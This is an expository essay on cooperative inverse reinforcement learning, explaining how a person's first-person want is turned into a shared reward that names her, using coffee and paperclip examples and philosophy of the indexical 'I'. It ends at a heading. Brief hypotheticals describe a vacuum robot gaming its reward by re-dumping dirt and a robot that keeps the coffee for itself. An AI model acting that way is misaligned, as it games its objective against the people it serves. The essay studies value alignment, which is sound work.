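# How assistance games turn a person's first-person wants into a reward a robot can share

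## First-person wants and the problem of a robot that copies them

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together. Both receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to find out what the person wants while it helps. Most assistance games derive from the model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), which calls the two players H, the human, and R, the robot.

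The model belongs to research on value alignment, the problem of giving a machine objectives that match those of the people it serves. People state their objectives badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention a vacuum robot from a standard textbook. If the robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. One response is to stop writing objectives by hand and have the machine learn them from what people do.

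A robot that copies a person's wants can end up with the wrong goal. Suppose a robot watches someone make coffee every morning, infers that the person wants coffee, and adopts that want. The robot now wants coffee for itself, whereas the person would have liked it to bring them coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this flaw in a few sentences, call it "easily fixed", and spend most of the paper on a different one. Their fix is to give the robot a permanent objective of maximising reward for the human, which it pursues better as it learns what the human's reward is. This works in the coffee example, but it depends on the phrase "the human", which identifies the person from the outside, while the person's own want identifies them as "I". Moving from "I" to "the human" is a real step, and describing it takes some vocabulary.

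### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn to act well from a numerical score. A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment, for instance that the person is at the desk and the coffee pot is empty. An *action* is something the system can do in a state. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The *reward* function assigns a number to what happens at each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over time. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81.

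Suppose a person at a desk is deciding whether to get coffee, with a discount factor of 0.9. Walking to the kitchen has a reward of −1, brewing has another −1, and drinking the coffee has a reward of c. Getting up is then worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81c, and staying put is worth 0. The person should go if c is 10, because the trip is worth 6.2, but should stay if c is 2, because it is worth −0.28.

In this vocabulary, a machine "wants" coffee if its reward function gives higher numbers to states in which the machine has coffee, whether or not it feels anything.

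Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas the ordinary problem starts with a reward and looks for a policy. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the example, an observer who knows the two costs and sees the person get up can solve the inequality −1.9 + 0.81c > 0 and conclude that c is more than about 2.35. The observer cannot narrow c down further, because 3 and 300 both fit the behaviour. For this reason, the paper characterises the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes all policies equally good.

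Real people do not always act optimally, and several versions of IRL assume only that a person takes better actions more often than worse ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a looser definition that includes these versions, in which IRL infers a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations.

The coffee case leaves another ambiguity, separate from the size of c. Suppose the observer has settled on 10. The reward could give 10 when this particular person has coffee, or when whoever is acting has coffee. As long as the person makes coffee alone and drinks it, the two rewards are equal at every step, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching. But a robot given the first reward would bring the person the cup, while a robot given the second would keep it.

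A robot that keeps the cup has applied IRL correctly. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in a discussion of self-driving cars. Engineers want a self-driving car to adopt the reward of whoever is driving, so that after studying human drivers it keeps itself in its lane rather than trying to keep them in theirs. An assistant has to leave the demonstrator in their role instead of taking it over as an apprentice would. The same recorded behaviour can be used to train either one, so the difference has to come from something other than the data.

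### Why "I" is not one more name

Philosophers have argued at length that "I" is more than a short way for a person to name herself, so her wanting coffee for herself may not settle who should get the coffee when a robot copies that want. The best-known argument comes from John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979).

Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart down the aisle on one side of a tall counter and back along the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Then he realised the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped and straightened the sack.

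From the start, Perry believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief was true and he was that shopper, but it only sent him round the counter again. He stopped when he thought "I am making a mess". Perry then tries to explain his stopping without the "I". Suppose he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess. This explains his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. The belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would explain it equally well if he also believed "I am de Gaulle". Descriptions have the same problem. Perry might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a certain chain of stores, but the thought that this philosopher is making a mess moves him only if he believes he is that philosopher. He could even be wrong about that, having shaved and forgotten it, and still be right that he is making a mess.

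Perry argues that the problem remains even when someone thinks directly of a man, without using a name or description. He imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees a man with a leaking sack, fails to recognise himself, and thinks "he is making a mess". That belief is about Perry, whatever anyone calls him, but it would make him push the cart faster to catch the man. The same problem arises with "now". A professor who has known all morning that the department meeting starts at noon gets up only when he thinks that it starts now.

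Some philosophers deny that the story shows anything special about "I". Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, describes an objection by Cappelen and Dever, who retell the story with Superman. A shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, keeps passing Superman, and changes course on realising that they are the same man. Here too, a belief about the right person fails to produce the right action, but the first person plays no part. Ninan accepts this point against the supermarket story and rebuilds the argument on another of Perry's examples. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Both want the bear to leave. Al believes that the bear will leave if he rolls up in a ball, so he rolls up. If what Al believes were a plain fact about the world that anyone could believe, Betty could believe it too, and since she shares his desire, she should also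 be moved to roll up. Yet she has no reason to. Rewording her belief as "if you roll up", "if Al rolls up" or "if the man in the red hat rolls up" doesn't give her one. Rewording does help when the confusion is only about names. For example, two people who both think of the dead author as Mark Twain, and who both want to visit Twain's grave, will set off for the same town.

Ninan's version seems to fit better here because everyone in it knows who everyone is, as H and R do in the kitchen. Perry returned to the question in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) and still held that there are some, in the sense he had meant. Whichever theory of belief is correct, a robot rewarded when the actor gets coffee will keep the cup.

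Perry's argument about beliefs also applies to the want in the coffee problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a case in which A wants to lead and B wants to follow. They behave differently, yet they favour exactly the same outcomes, those in which A leads and B follows, so a list of the outcomes each prefers would miss the difference between them. Conversely, two people who both want to lead would describe their wants in the same words and would both push to the front, but they cannot both get what they want. "Having the same want" can therefore mean being in the same frame of mind or being satisfied by the same outcome. The robot that copies its owner's want for coffee shares the owner's frame of mind, but the owner needed it to be satisfied by the same outcome.

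### Three kinds of want

Philosophers separate three kinds of want, and the Latin labels are common enough in the literature to be worth knowing.

A *first-person* want (*de se*) is a want about oneself as oneself. H's want "that I have coffee" is one.

A *want about a particular person* (*de re*) concerns a specific individual, however one describes them. For example, a friend of H wants H to have coffee. If H is the woman at the corner desk, then the friend wants the woman at the corner desk to have coffee, even if he doesn't know where H sits.

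A *de dicto* want is about whoever fits a description. For example, a host wants whoever is thirsty to have coffee. If a visitor is thirsty and H is not, the host's want is about the visitor having coffee and does not concern H.

Usage varies a little. Ninan, for example, uses *de dicto* for every attitude that is not first-personal, including both the friend's want and the host's.

When a machine learns by copying wants, only first-person wants change their target. If R copies the friend's want, R wants coffee for H. If R copies the host's want, R wants coffee for the thirsty. But if R faithfully copies H's first-person want for coffee, R wants coffee for itself instead of for H.

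### Centred worlds and the notation u(w, i)

A first-person want written as a formula has to be a function of something, and the usual choice is a possible world, meaning one complete way that things could be. David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) retells an example from W. V. Quine that shows the difficulty with this. A dog is chasing a cat, and the cat wants to be on a roof. The cat's want could be described as the set of worlds in which it is on the roof, and its fear as the set in which the dog has caught it. But some worlds contain many similar cats, one of them safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws. We can't say whether the cat wants or fears such a world until we know which of those cats it is.

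Quine suggested marking a point in each world. The cat then wants the marked worlds whose mark falls on a cat on a roof and fears those whose mark falls on a cat in a dog's jaws, and no marked world is both. Marked worlds are called *centred worlds*. Lewis preferred to mark an inhabitant, since two creatures might conceivably occupy one place, so a centred world becomes a pair (w, i) of a world w and an individual i in it. In *What Are Centered Worlds?*, Liao (2012) borrows Lewis's comparison of a possible world to a map and a centred world to the same map with an arrow marked "you are here". Liao also shows that it is hard to say exactly what the arrow points at if there are time travellers or two individuals in one place. This difficulty does not arise in a kitchen with one human and one robot. Many writers add a time to the pair, which matters for wants about the present moment and can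 be left out of the formula until then.

Lewis's account of desire fits first-person wants directly, because it says that to want coffee is to want a property for oneself, the property of having coffee. Decision theory hardly changes on this account. Each centred world gets a probability and a utility, and the value of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of the utilities.

The function u(w, i) gives the value of being individual i in world w, according to a given want. For the want "that I have coffee", u(w, i) is 1 if i has coffee in w and 0 if not. Three worlds are enough to compare the kinds of want. In w1, H is thirsty and gets the cup. In w2, H is thirsty and R gets the cup. In w3, a visitor is the only thirsty person and gets the cup.

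| Want | (w1, H) | (w1, R) | (w2, H) | (w2, R) | (w3, H) | (w3, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that I have coffee" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "that H have coffee" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "that whoever is thirsty have coffee" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the lower two rows, the number doesn't depend on which individual one is. These wants are about how the world is, and the notation includes them as the special case where i makes no difference. Lewis claimed that every want fits the scheme. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that many of our desires rank outcomes in which we don't exist, so no i in those outcomes can stand for us.

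The top row is a small version of the coffee problem. As long as H knows that she is H, she gives no probability to being R, so only the values u(w, H) affect her choices, and she acts to bring about w1. Her behaviour therefore gives no evidence about the values u(w, R). A robot that copies the want keeps the function u but substitutes itself for i. It then gets 0 in w1 and 1 in w2, so it works for w2, against H, even though they have the same function.

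Moral philosophers draw the same distinction. An egoist holds that each person should pursue his or her own well-being, while an egotist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses the word, thinks that everyone should pursue the egotist's well-being. H may be neither in general, but for this one cup she needs the robot to pursue what she wants, as an egotist would have it do.

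An assistance game gives H and R the same reward at every step. In CIRL, that reward depends on the state of the world, the two players' actions, and a hidden parameter that describes H's wants. The reward function has no input for which of the two players one is. In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner calls such contents egalitarian, because they depict the world as viewed from nowhere, and calls properties egocentric, because they depict it from the subject's perspective. H's want is egocentric, and u(w, i) gives H and R different numbers in the same world. The task is to turn u(w, i) into a reward that R can share because it doesn't vary with i, and that still makes getting the coffee to H the best thing R can do.

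## Writing the want as one reward for both players

The number u(w, i) varies with i, and the simplest remedy is to always set i to H. Then u(w, H) depends only on the world w, so a human and a robot can both use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an easy fix for the coffee problem. It requires a game that already labels one player H, as their definition of CIRL does.

### The parts of the game

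A CIRL game is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. In a Markov game, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the players' actions in it. A CIRL game has eight parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of world states s | Who has the cup, and whether the pot is full |
| A^H | The actions open to H | Stay at the desk, or go and get the cup |
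| A^R | The actions open to R | Stay put, bring H the cup, or keep the cup |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | If R carries the cup, it spills one time in fifty |
| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters θ | "H wants coffee" and "H wants tea" |
| R(s, aH, aR; θ) | The reward, a number for each state, pair of actions and parameter | 1 if H has the drink she wants |
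| P0(s0, θ) | The probability of each combination of starting state and parameter | The pot is full, and coffee is twice as likely as tea |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |

Here aH and aR are the actions that H and R choose. The letter R stands for both the robot and the reward function, but only the reward function has brackets after it.

The game starts with a draw of the initial state and θ from the distribution P0. Only H observes θ, but both players know P0. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action, and receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ). Each also sees the other's action. The transition rule then produces the next state, while θ stays the same throughout the game.

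Both players' policies can depend on all the past states and actions, but only H's can also depend on θ. Neither policy takes the rewards as input, so R tries to maximize a reward it doesn't observe. If R could observe it, R could bring H a cup of coffee and tell from a reward of 1 or 0 which drink she wanted.

P0 is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ, so the starting state can be evidence about θ. For example, a coffee-stained mug on the desk may make it more likely that H wants coffee than tea, before H has moved.

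Ten years on, researchers still use this structure and vary the details. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns instead of moving at the same time. The game in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400 possible reward parameters, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier small-scale games. *AssistanceZero* traces assistance games both to CIRL and to an older "hidden-goal" model by Fern and colleagues, in which the human is part of the robot's environment. In CIRL, she is a player who chooses her actions with the robot in mind.

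### Sharing a reward without adopting it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues seem at first to contradict themselves. They don't want the robot to "adopt the human reward function as its own", because the robot would then want coffee. Yet they also say a key property of CIRL is that the same reward function determines what both players get.

There is no contradiction, because "the human's reward function" can mean either u with its second slot open or u with H in that slot. A robot that adopts the open function puts itself in the slot and maximises u(w, R). The warning in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is about this robot. A CIRL robot instead maximises u(w, H).

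H, R or anyone else can look at a world, check whether H has coffee, and compute the same value of u(w, H). Naming H in the function is like replacing "ten metres from here" with "ten metres from the front door", which people in different rooms can agree on. H loses nothing by the change, because only u(w, H) ever affected her choices.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot with an employee. An employee who fetches his manager's coffee has wants of his own. In what economists call the principal–agent problem, the manager tries to set his pay so that u(w, employee) tracks u(w, manager), and he serves her interests by pursuing his own. The robot in CIRL starts with no wants of its own, so there is no u(w, R) to align, and any misalignment comes from what the robot does not know about H.

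Algebraically, then, the fix is as easy as claimed, since it replaces one symbol. But the definition introduces H as a player in its first line, and the game doesn't cover how a robot in a real kitchen works out which person is H.

### One cup of coffee

Suppose there is one cup of coffee, and H, R or a neighbour may end up with it. A designer could write three different rewards after hearing H say "I want coffee".

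| Reward | H gets the cup | R gets the cup | The neighbour gets the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied want, u(w, R) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled reward, u(w, H) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Someone has coffee" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot with the copied want keeps the cup, while one with the labelled reward, which names H, gives it to her. The bottom row shows the reward that remains if the designer deletes the "I" instead of replacing it. That reward is no longer selfish, but it also leaves out H, so the robot is rewarded equally whoever gets the cup. If walking reduces its reward, the cup goes to whoever is closest.

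Now suppose that getting up to fetch the cup costs H 0.3. The labelled reward becomes 1 if H ends up with the cup, minus 0.3 if H makes the trip. Assume that if R keeps the cup, H finds it gone when she gets there. The shared reward for each pair of actions is then:

| | R stays put | R brings H the cup | R keeps the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| H stays at the desk | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H goes to get the cup | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

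Bringing the cup is R's best action if H stays at her desk, and no other action beats it if she gets up. The best pair of actions is for H to stay and R to bring the cup. R's trip lowers the reward only as much as H minds it. If the trip uses electricity and H minds that by 0.05, the best pair is worth 0.95. R should go as long as the trip lowers the reward by less than 0.3.

The cost needs a label just as the coffee does, because H wants both "that I have coffee" and "that I don't have to get up", and each "I" refers to H. If the designer labels the coffee but writes the cost as "minus 0.3 if anyone makes the trip", the reward is 0.7 whether R brings the cup or H gets it herself. The robot is meant to spare H the walk, but this reward gives R no reason to do so.

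With the copied want, the two players would be rivals for the cup, and no pair of policies would be best for both. With a shared reward there is a best pair, though the players can still fail to find it. If H is used to getting up and R is used to staying put, they earn 0.7, and neither can do better by changing alone. H would get 0 by staying at her desk while R does nothing, and R would still earn 0.7 by setting off while H is already on her way. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the optimal pair is the best that H and R could do if they coordinated perfectly before H learned θ. They leave it to future work to explain how two independent players would reach it.

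A shared reward also makes planning easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single imaginary planner who can't see θ can work out the best pair of strategies for H and R. At each step, the planner picks an action for R and a rule that tells H what to do for each possible θ. The number of options grows quickly with the number of possible θs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, and H wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The planner has 4² × 4 = 64 options per step with these two recipes, and would have more than four million with ten. The paper's method reduces the options to R's four actions. Because H knows θ, the planner can calculate her best reply instead of trying every rule.

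### Where the "I" goes

In a finished game, it is easy to miss that H has replaced "I", because this can happen before anyone writes the reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, H and R make office supplies, and θ is the weight H puts on paperclips relative to staples. The state records the round and how many paperclips and staples H owns. The reward is θ × (paperclips made) + (1 − θ) × (staples made).

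Neither "I" nor H appears in that formula. H would have put her want as "that I have more paperclips", and it became a want about H when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided what the state would count. The formula rewards making things, whoever ends up with them. It serves H because the state has no entry for a pile that belongs to R, so whatever either player makes can only add to hers. If another designer added a drawer for R and an action for filling it, R would earn just as much under the same formula by putting the paperclips in its own drawer. The designer would have to rewrite the reward to count what H's pile gains. Anyone who checks a reward like this has to read the description of the state as closely as the formula.

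Other games leave out the beneficiary. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, both players receive 1 if they make the recipe H wants, and 0 otherwise. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) has a similar game, ChefWorld, where the state is the condition of the spinach, the tomatoes and the bread. H's preferences decide what counts as success, but neither game records who eats the meal, so the reward would be the same if a neighbour ate it. This doesn't matter in the experiments, which stop when the food is ready, but a household robot with such a reward would have no reason to bring the meal to H.

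"The human's reward" can therefore mean a reward that H's preferences determine, or a reward for what happens to H. CIRL requires only the first. The labelled reward for coffee is also about what happens to H, because H wants the coffee for herself. If she wanted her neighbour to have it, the correct shared reward would be 0, 0 and 1 across the columns of the coffee table.

### Swapping two people

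H and R receive the same reward, but that reward is partial to H because it depends on how things go for her in particular. People tend to expect a shared standard to be impartial, so a test that distinguishes the two ideas is useful.

The exchange σ swaps two people in a state completely, so that each has the other's place, possessions, thirst and everything else, but leaves θ unchanged. The reward is partial between those two people if R(σ(s), aH, aR; θ) differs from R(s, aH, aR; θ) in at least one state s.

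When H has the cup, exchanging H and the neighbour lowers the labelled reward from 1 to 0, while "someone has coffee" stays at 1. The copied want stays at 0, but it is not impartial, because exchanging H and R instead raises it to 1. It treats H and the neighbour alike because it is partial to R. A designer should therefore run the test on every pair that matters and check whether the reward rises or falls.

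The exchange between H and the neighbour has to be complete. Suppose the want is that whoever is thirsty has coffee, and H is thirsty and has the cup. If only the cup moves to the neighbour, the reward drops from 1 to 0, and the want looks partial to H. If the thirst moves too, the reward stays at 1, as it should, because the want is about whoever is thirsty and not H in particular.

The right result of the test depends on what H wants. If she wants coffee for herself, the reward should change after the exchange, but if she is a host who wants the thirsty to have coffee, it should stay the same. The test also cannot detect anything the state leaves out. In the cooking games, exchanging H and the neighbour changes nothing in the state, so the reward stays the same. In the office-supplies game, the exchange would give H's paperclips to the neighbour, but the game has no state in which the neighbour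 owns them.

Philosophers of language have a related check, which holds the world fixed and changes who "I" refers to. Ninan (2009), in *De Se Attitudes*, follows Andy Egan in calling a content "boring" if its truth value stays the same under this change and "interesting" if it can vary. These correspond to Turner's egalitarian and egocentric contents. "That H has coffee" is boring, while "that I have coffee" is interesting. The labelled reward is common to both players because it is boring, but it is still partial to H because it changes when H trades places with someone else.

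We can run both checks at once on the original want. Suppose H has the cup and "I" refers to H. If we swap H and R in the world and also let "I" refer to R, the want "that I have coffee" still has the value 1, because "I" refers to whoever has the cup in both cases. H's first-person want contains no one's name, which is why R can copy it so easily. Replacing "I" with H makes the want depend on one particular person instead of on who "I" refers to.

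### Rewards for what the players do

The CIRL reward depends on both players' actions as well as the state. In the coffee example, H's walk to the kitchen lowers the reward by 0.3 and R's walk doesn't, even if the cup ends up in the same place. A reward that depended only on the state could make this distinction only if the state recorded who had walked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do use a state-only reward for a fast approximate method. That reward adds up features of the state, each with a weight from θ, so a designer who wants to spare H effort would need to add a feature such as "H is out of her chair".

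A reward that depends on actions can also represent H's preferences about how R does something. If she is on the phone, she may prefer that R not grind the beans now, even though the coffee would be the same. Grinding is fine while she is doing something else, so separate rewards for each player's action would miss this preference. R(s, aH, aR; θ) can represent it because it can assign any number to any combination of actions. H may also want to do something herself, such as make the coffee for a guest, and such wants cause other difficulties.

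*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead drops the state. In each round, the human has a preference and picks an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference and picks its own action. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the two actions and the preference. A designer describing the kitchen this way would have nowhere to record who has the cup, so the assistant's list of actions would have to include the person, with "bring the cup to H" and "bring the cup to the neighbour" as separate entries.

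The swap test is harder to run on H and R themselves, because a full swap would have to include what they do as well as what they have, and the two players often can't do the same things. In ChefWorld, for example, only R can purée tomatoes or toast bread. Swapping H with a neighbour, who isn't a player, avoids the problem.

### How hearers deal with a speaker's "I"

People face the robot's problem whenever somebody else says "I". Torre (2010), in *Centered Assertion*, discusses an example of Egan's in which a speaker shouts "My pants are on fire!" If hearers adopted the speaker's belief unchanged, each would come to think "my pants are on fire" and run around the room trying to put them out. Hearers don't do this, so either the speaker isn't asserting a first-person belief or hearers change the belief before adopting it.

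Egan answers that a hearer can adopt a first-person belief unchanged when the two people are in the same situation. Bond and Felix are in a small submarine together, so if one says that they are near Sydney, the other can safely believe "I am near Sydney." The same condition works for wants. R can safely copy H's want if u(w, H) and u(w, R) are equal in every world that might result. A self-driving car that copied its passenger's want to be at the airport would take the passenger there, provided the passenger stayed in the car. But if there is only one cup of coffee, R can't safely copy H's want for it, because u(w, H) and u(w, R) are never both 1.

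Torre objects that Egan's answer fails for people in different situations, using a story from David Lewis. You and another prisoner are in identical cells. The left cell's door leads to freedom and the right cell's door leads to the gallows, and neither of you knows which cell is yours. The other prisoner overhears the guards and tells you that you are on the left. You believe him and walk free. What he told you can't be a belief that you both hold in the first person, because if he also came to think "I am on the left", he would walk to the gallows. Torre proposes using worlds with several marked individuals, in a fixed order. Either you are on the left and he is on the right, or the reverse, and his remark rules out the second possibility for both of you.

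Ninan adds a rule for keeping track of the marks. If the first mark always stood for whoever holds the belief, it would switch from the speaker to the hearer as the belief passed between them, and the hearer would again believe that their own pants are on fire. So the two people in a conversation need a fixed order, though either order will do. If the order is John and then Mary, the first mark stands for John even in a description of what Mary believes. When John says "my pants are on fire", the content is that the person the first mark stands for has pants that are on fire. When Mary says the same words, the content has the two marks swapped.

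This is very close to how CIRL treats H and R. The labels are places in a fixed order, and "the first player has coffee" is true in the same worlds whether H or R is thinking about it. In Ninan's account, Mary can only believe something about the first person in the order by thinking of him as the person she is talking to, so she still uses "I" to find her own place. Similarly, in CIRL the reward is the same for both players and no longer depends on who "I" is, but their policies still do, because R has to know that aR is the action it controls and that aH is someone else's.

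Weber's *Being at the Centre* leaves the content with a single centre and changes the account of how it reaches the hearer. In his model, when Ani shouts to Aren from behind a tree, "There is a puddle over here," Aren hears the words, takes them to be true from the speaker's position, works out that the speaker is behind the tree in front of him, and concludes that there is a puddle behind that tree. In the kitchen example, R would hear "I want coffee", take it to be true of the speaker, identify the speaker as the woman at the desk, and conclude that she wants coffee for herself. In a CIRL game, the designer has already identified the speaker by writing H.

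Schwarz (2026), in *Integrating centred information*, prefers an approach like Weber's, partly because contents with several centres don't fit neatly into standard decision theory. A labelled reward avoids that objection because, once H is in the slot, it is an ordinary function of states and actions, and the usual planning methods work on it unchanged.

Schwarz, writing about the senses, imagines a creature whose only eye is somewhere else and sends its signals by radio. When the eye signals a red wall ahead, the creature should conclude that the wall is ahead of its eye, not ahead of itself. If the creature had several such organs, he suggests, each signal could carry a tag for where it came from, which would make several centres unnecessary. The label H tags a want in the same way, and a robot that stored the want without the label would make the same mistake as a creature that took the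 wall to be ahead of itself.

The accounts of conversation, unlike the CIRL definition, give one party a description by which to identify the other. Weber points out that a hearer who knows almost nothing about a speaker can start by thinking of them as whoever produced the words he is now hearing, and find out later who it was. The CIRL definition just stipulates that the actions R observes in the place marked aH are H's.

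## Learning the reward from what the human does and says

The definition of CIRL names H as the person the reward is about, but R has to use her actions to work out what she wants.

### The belief R carries

R starts from the prior in P0 and keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. Each time H acts, R multiplies the probability of each θ by the chance that H would act that way if that θ were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the prior makes H twice as likely to want coffee as tea, and she walks towards the coffee pot with probability 0.9 when she wants coffee and 0.1 when she wants tea. If she does walk towards it, coffee gets 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6 and tea gets 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.033. After rescaling, R gives coffee a probability of about 0.95.

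Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that R needs to remember nothing about the past except its belief about θ. Their proof uses the imaginary planner who can't see θ and so faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the pair of s and θ, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and ten possible recipes has 10,000 hidden states. For every pair of policies in the game, the planner has a policy that earns the same total reward. Since a planner in a POMDP can act optimally on its belief alone, the game has an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the present state and R's belief. If the kitchen is in the same state on two mornings and R has the same belief, R should take the same action.

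Cooperative games with private information are usually much harder to solve than CIRL, because the planner has to treat each player's whole history of observations as hidden, and the histories get longer at every step. In CIRL, H's only private information is θ, which she knows from the start. But a real R can't rely on H to follow her part of the planner's plan, so it has to assume something about how she chooses her actions, and that assumption determines what R infers from them.

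### Two staples

In the office-supplies game, θ is the weight H puts on paperclips relative to staples. The game shows the whole process in two moves. H first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and R then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

R's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose R assumes that H makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If H makes two staples, R's belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6.

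Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when R acts alone and will get no more evidence, it should act as if θ equaled this mean. This is true in this game because the reward is a weighted sum, so averaging it over θ gives the same number as computing it with the average θ.

| R's option | Expected reward at θ = 1/6 |
|---|---|
| 90 staples | 5/6 × 90 = 75 |
| 50 of each | 1/6 × 50 + 5/6 × 50 = 50 |
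| 90 paperclips | 1/6 × 90 = 15 |

R makes 90 staples. Even if θ is almost 1/3, the staples are worth about 60, so no other choice would be better for any value of θ that R considers possible.

This calculation also uses the label H. R rescales its belief in each θ by the probability that *H* would make two staples given that θ. The formula doesn't include the probability that somebody else made them, because the action reaches R already labeled as H's. If a colleague made the staples and R recorded them as H's work, R would still arrive at a mean of 1/6 and make 90 staples. For an H with a θ of 0.9, those staples would be worth 9, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

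### Demonstrating in order to teach

The rule with thirds is only an illustration. If H ignored R and maximised the reward from her own two items, she would make two staples when θ was below 0.5, two paperclips when it was above, and one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three options tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour *demonstration by expert*, and much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes it.

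An R that expects this behaviour replies to two staples with 90 staples, to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each. H can now work out the total reward, from her items and R's together, for each thing she might make:

| H makes | R makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92 × (1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
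| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 × θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, H slightly prefers staples, and an expert would make two of them. If she makes one of each instead, the reward from her own items falls by 0.02, but the reward from R's items rises by 4.1. Making one of each is best whenever its total reward, 51, is more than both 92 × (1 − θ) and 92 × θ, so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. R's replies are still its best ones after H changes her rule, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

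If R could see θ, it would make 50 of each when θ was between 4/9 and 5/9 (about 0.444 and 0.556). H's choice therefore gives R almost all the information it could use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if those demonstrations are not the best way to do the task. A robot that assumes they show the best way to do the task will misread them.

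"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also compares expert and teaching demonstrations on a grid where some squares are worth more than others. The human, H, steers the robot, R, for the first half of the game, and then R takes over from a random square. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best square and stays there, so R learns little beyond where that square is. A teaching demonstration also visits other good squares. Over 500 random rewards with three or ten features, R did better after the teaching demonstrations. An algorithm played H, so the experiment tests whether teaching helps, not whether people teach this way. Teaching worked best when R expected H to be fairly good but imperfect. If R expects H to act randomly, it learns nothing from her. If it expects her to be perfect, many rewards predict the same path, so H cannot show R which one is hers.

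*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a case where an R that assumes expert behaviour can't learn the right goal however carefully H acts. H and R are building one of two shapes from blocks, with two blocks still to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. H wants A, so she puts a block at the side. An expert who wanted A would always do this, and one who wanted B would do it half the time. If R's prior for A is b, its belief in A becomes b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b). With a prior of 1/4, this is 0.4, so R still thinks B is more likely and puts its block on top, and H gets shape B. Her only other move is to put a block on top, which also makes A impossible. R makes this mistake whenever its prior for A is below 1/3.

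R can work out H's goal by supposing that she expects a simple robot to read her actions as an expert's. Someone who wanted B would then do better to start on top, because that move only makes sense for B, while starting at the side might make the simple robot think she wants A. So if H starts at the side, she must want A. As H approaches perfect rationality, R's belief in A approaches 1 from any prior above zero. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has its own signals and signalling doesn't reduce H's reward. The other evidence comes from calculations on the block game, with no human players. If the simple robot she imagines almost never makes mistakes and R starts out strongly favouring B, the two openings are worth nearly the same to someone who wants B. R could then learn from H's choice only if she acted on tiny differences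 in value.

### One trip for coffee, three readings

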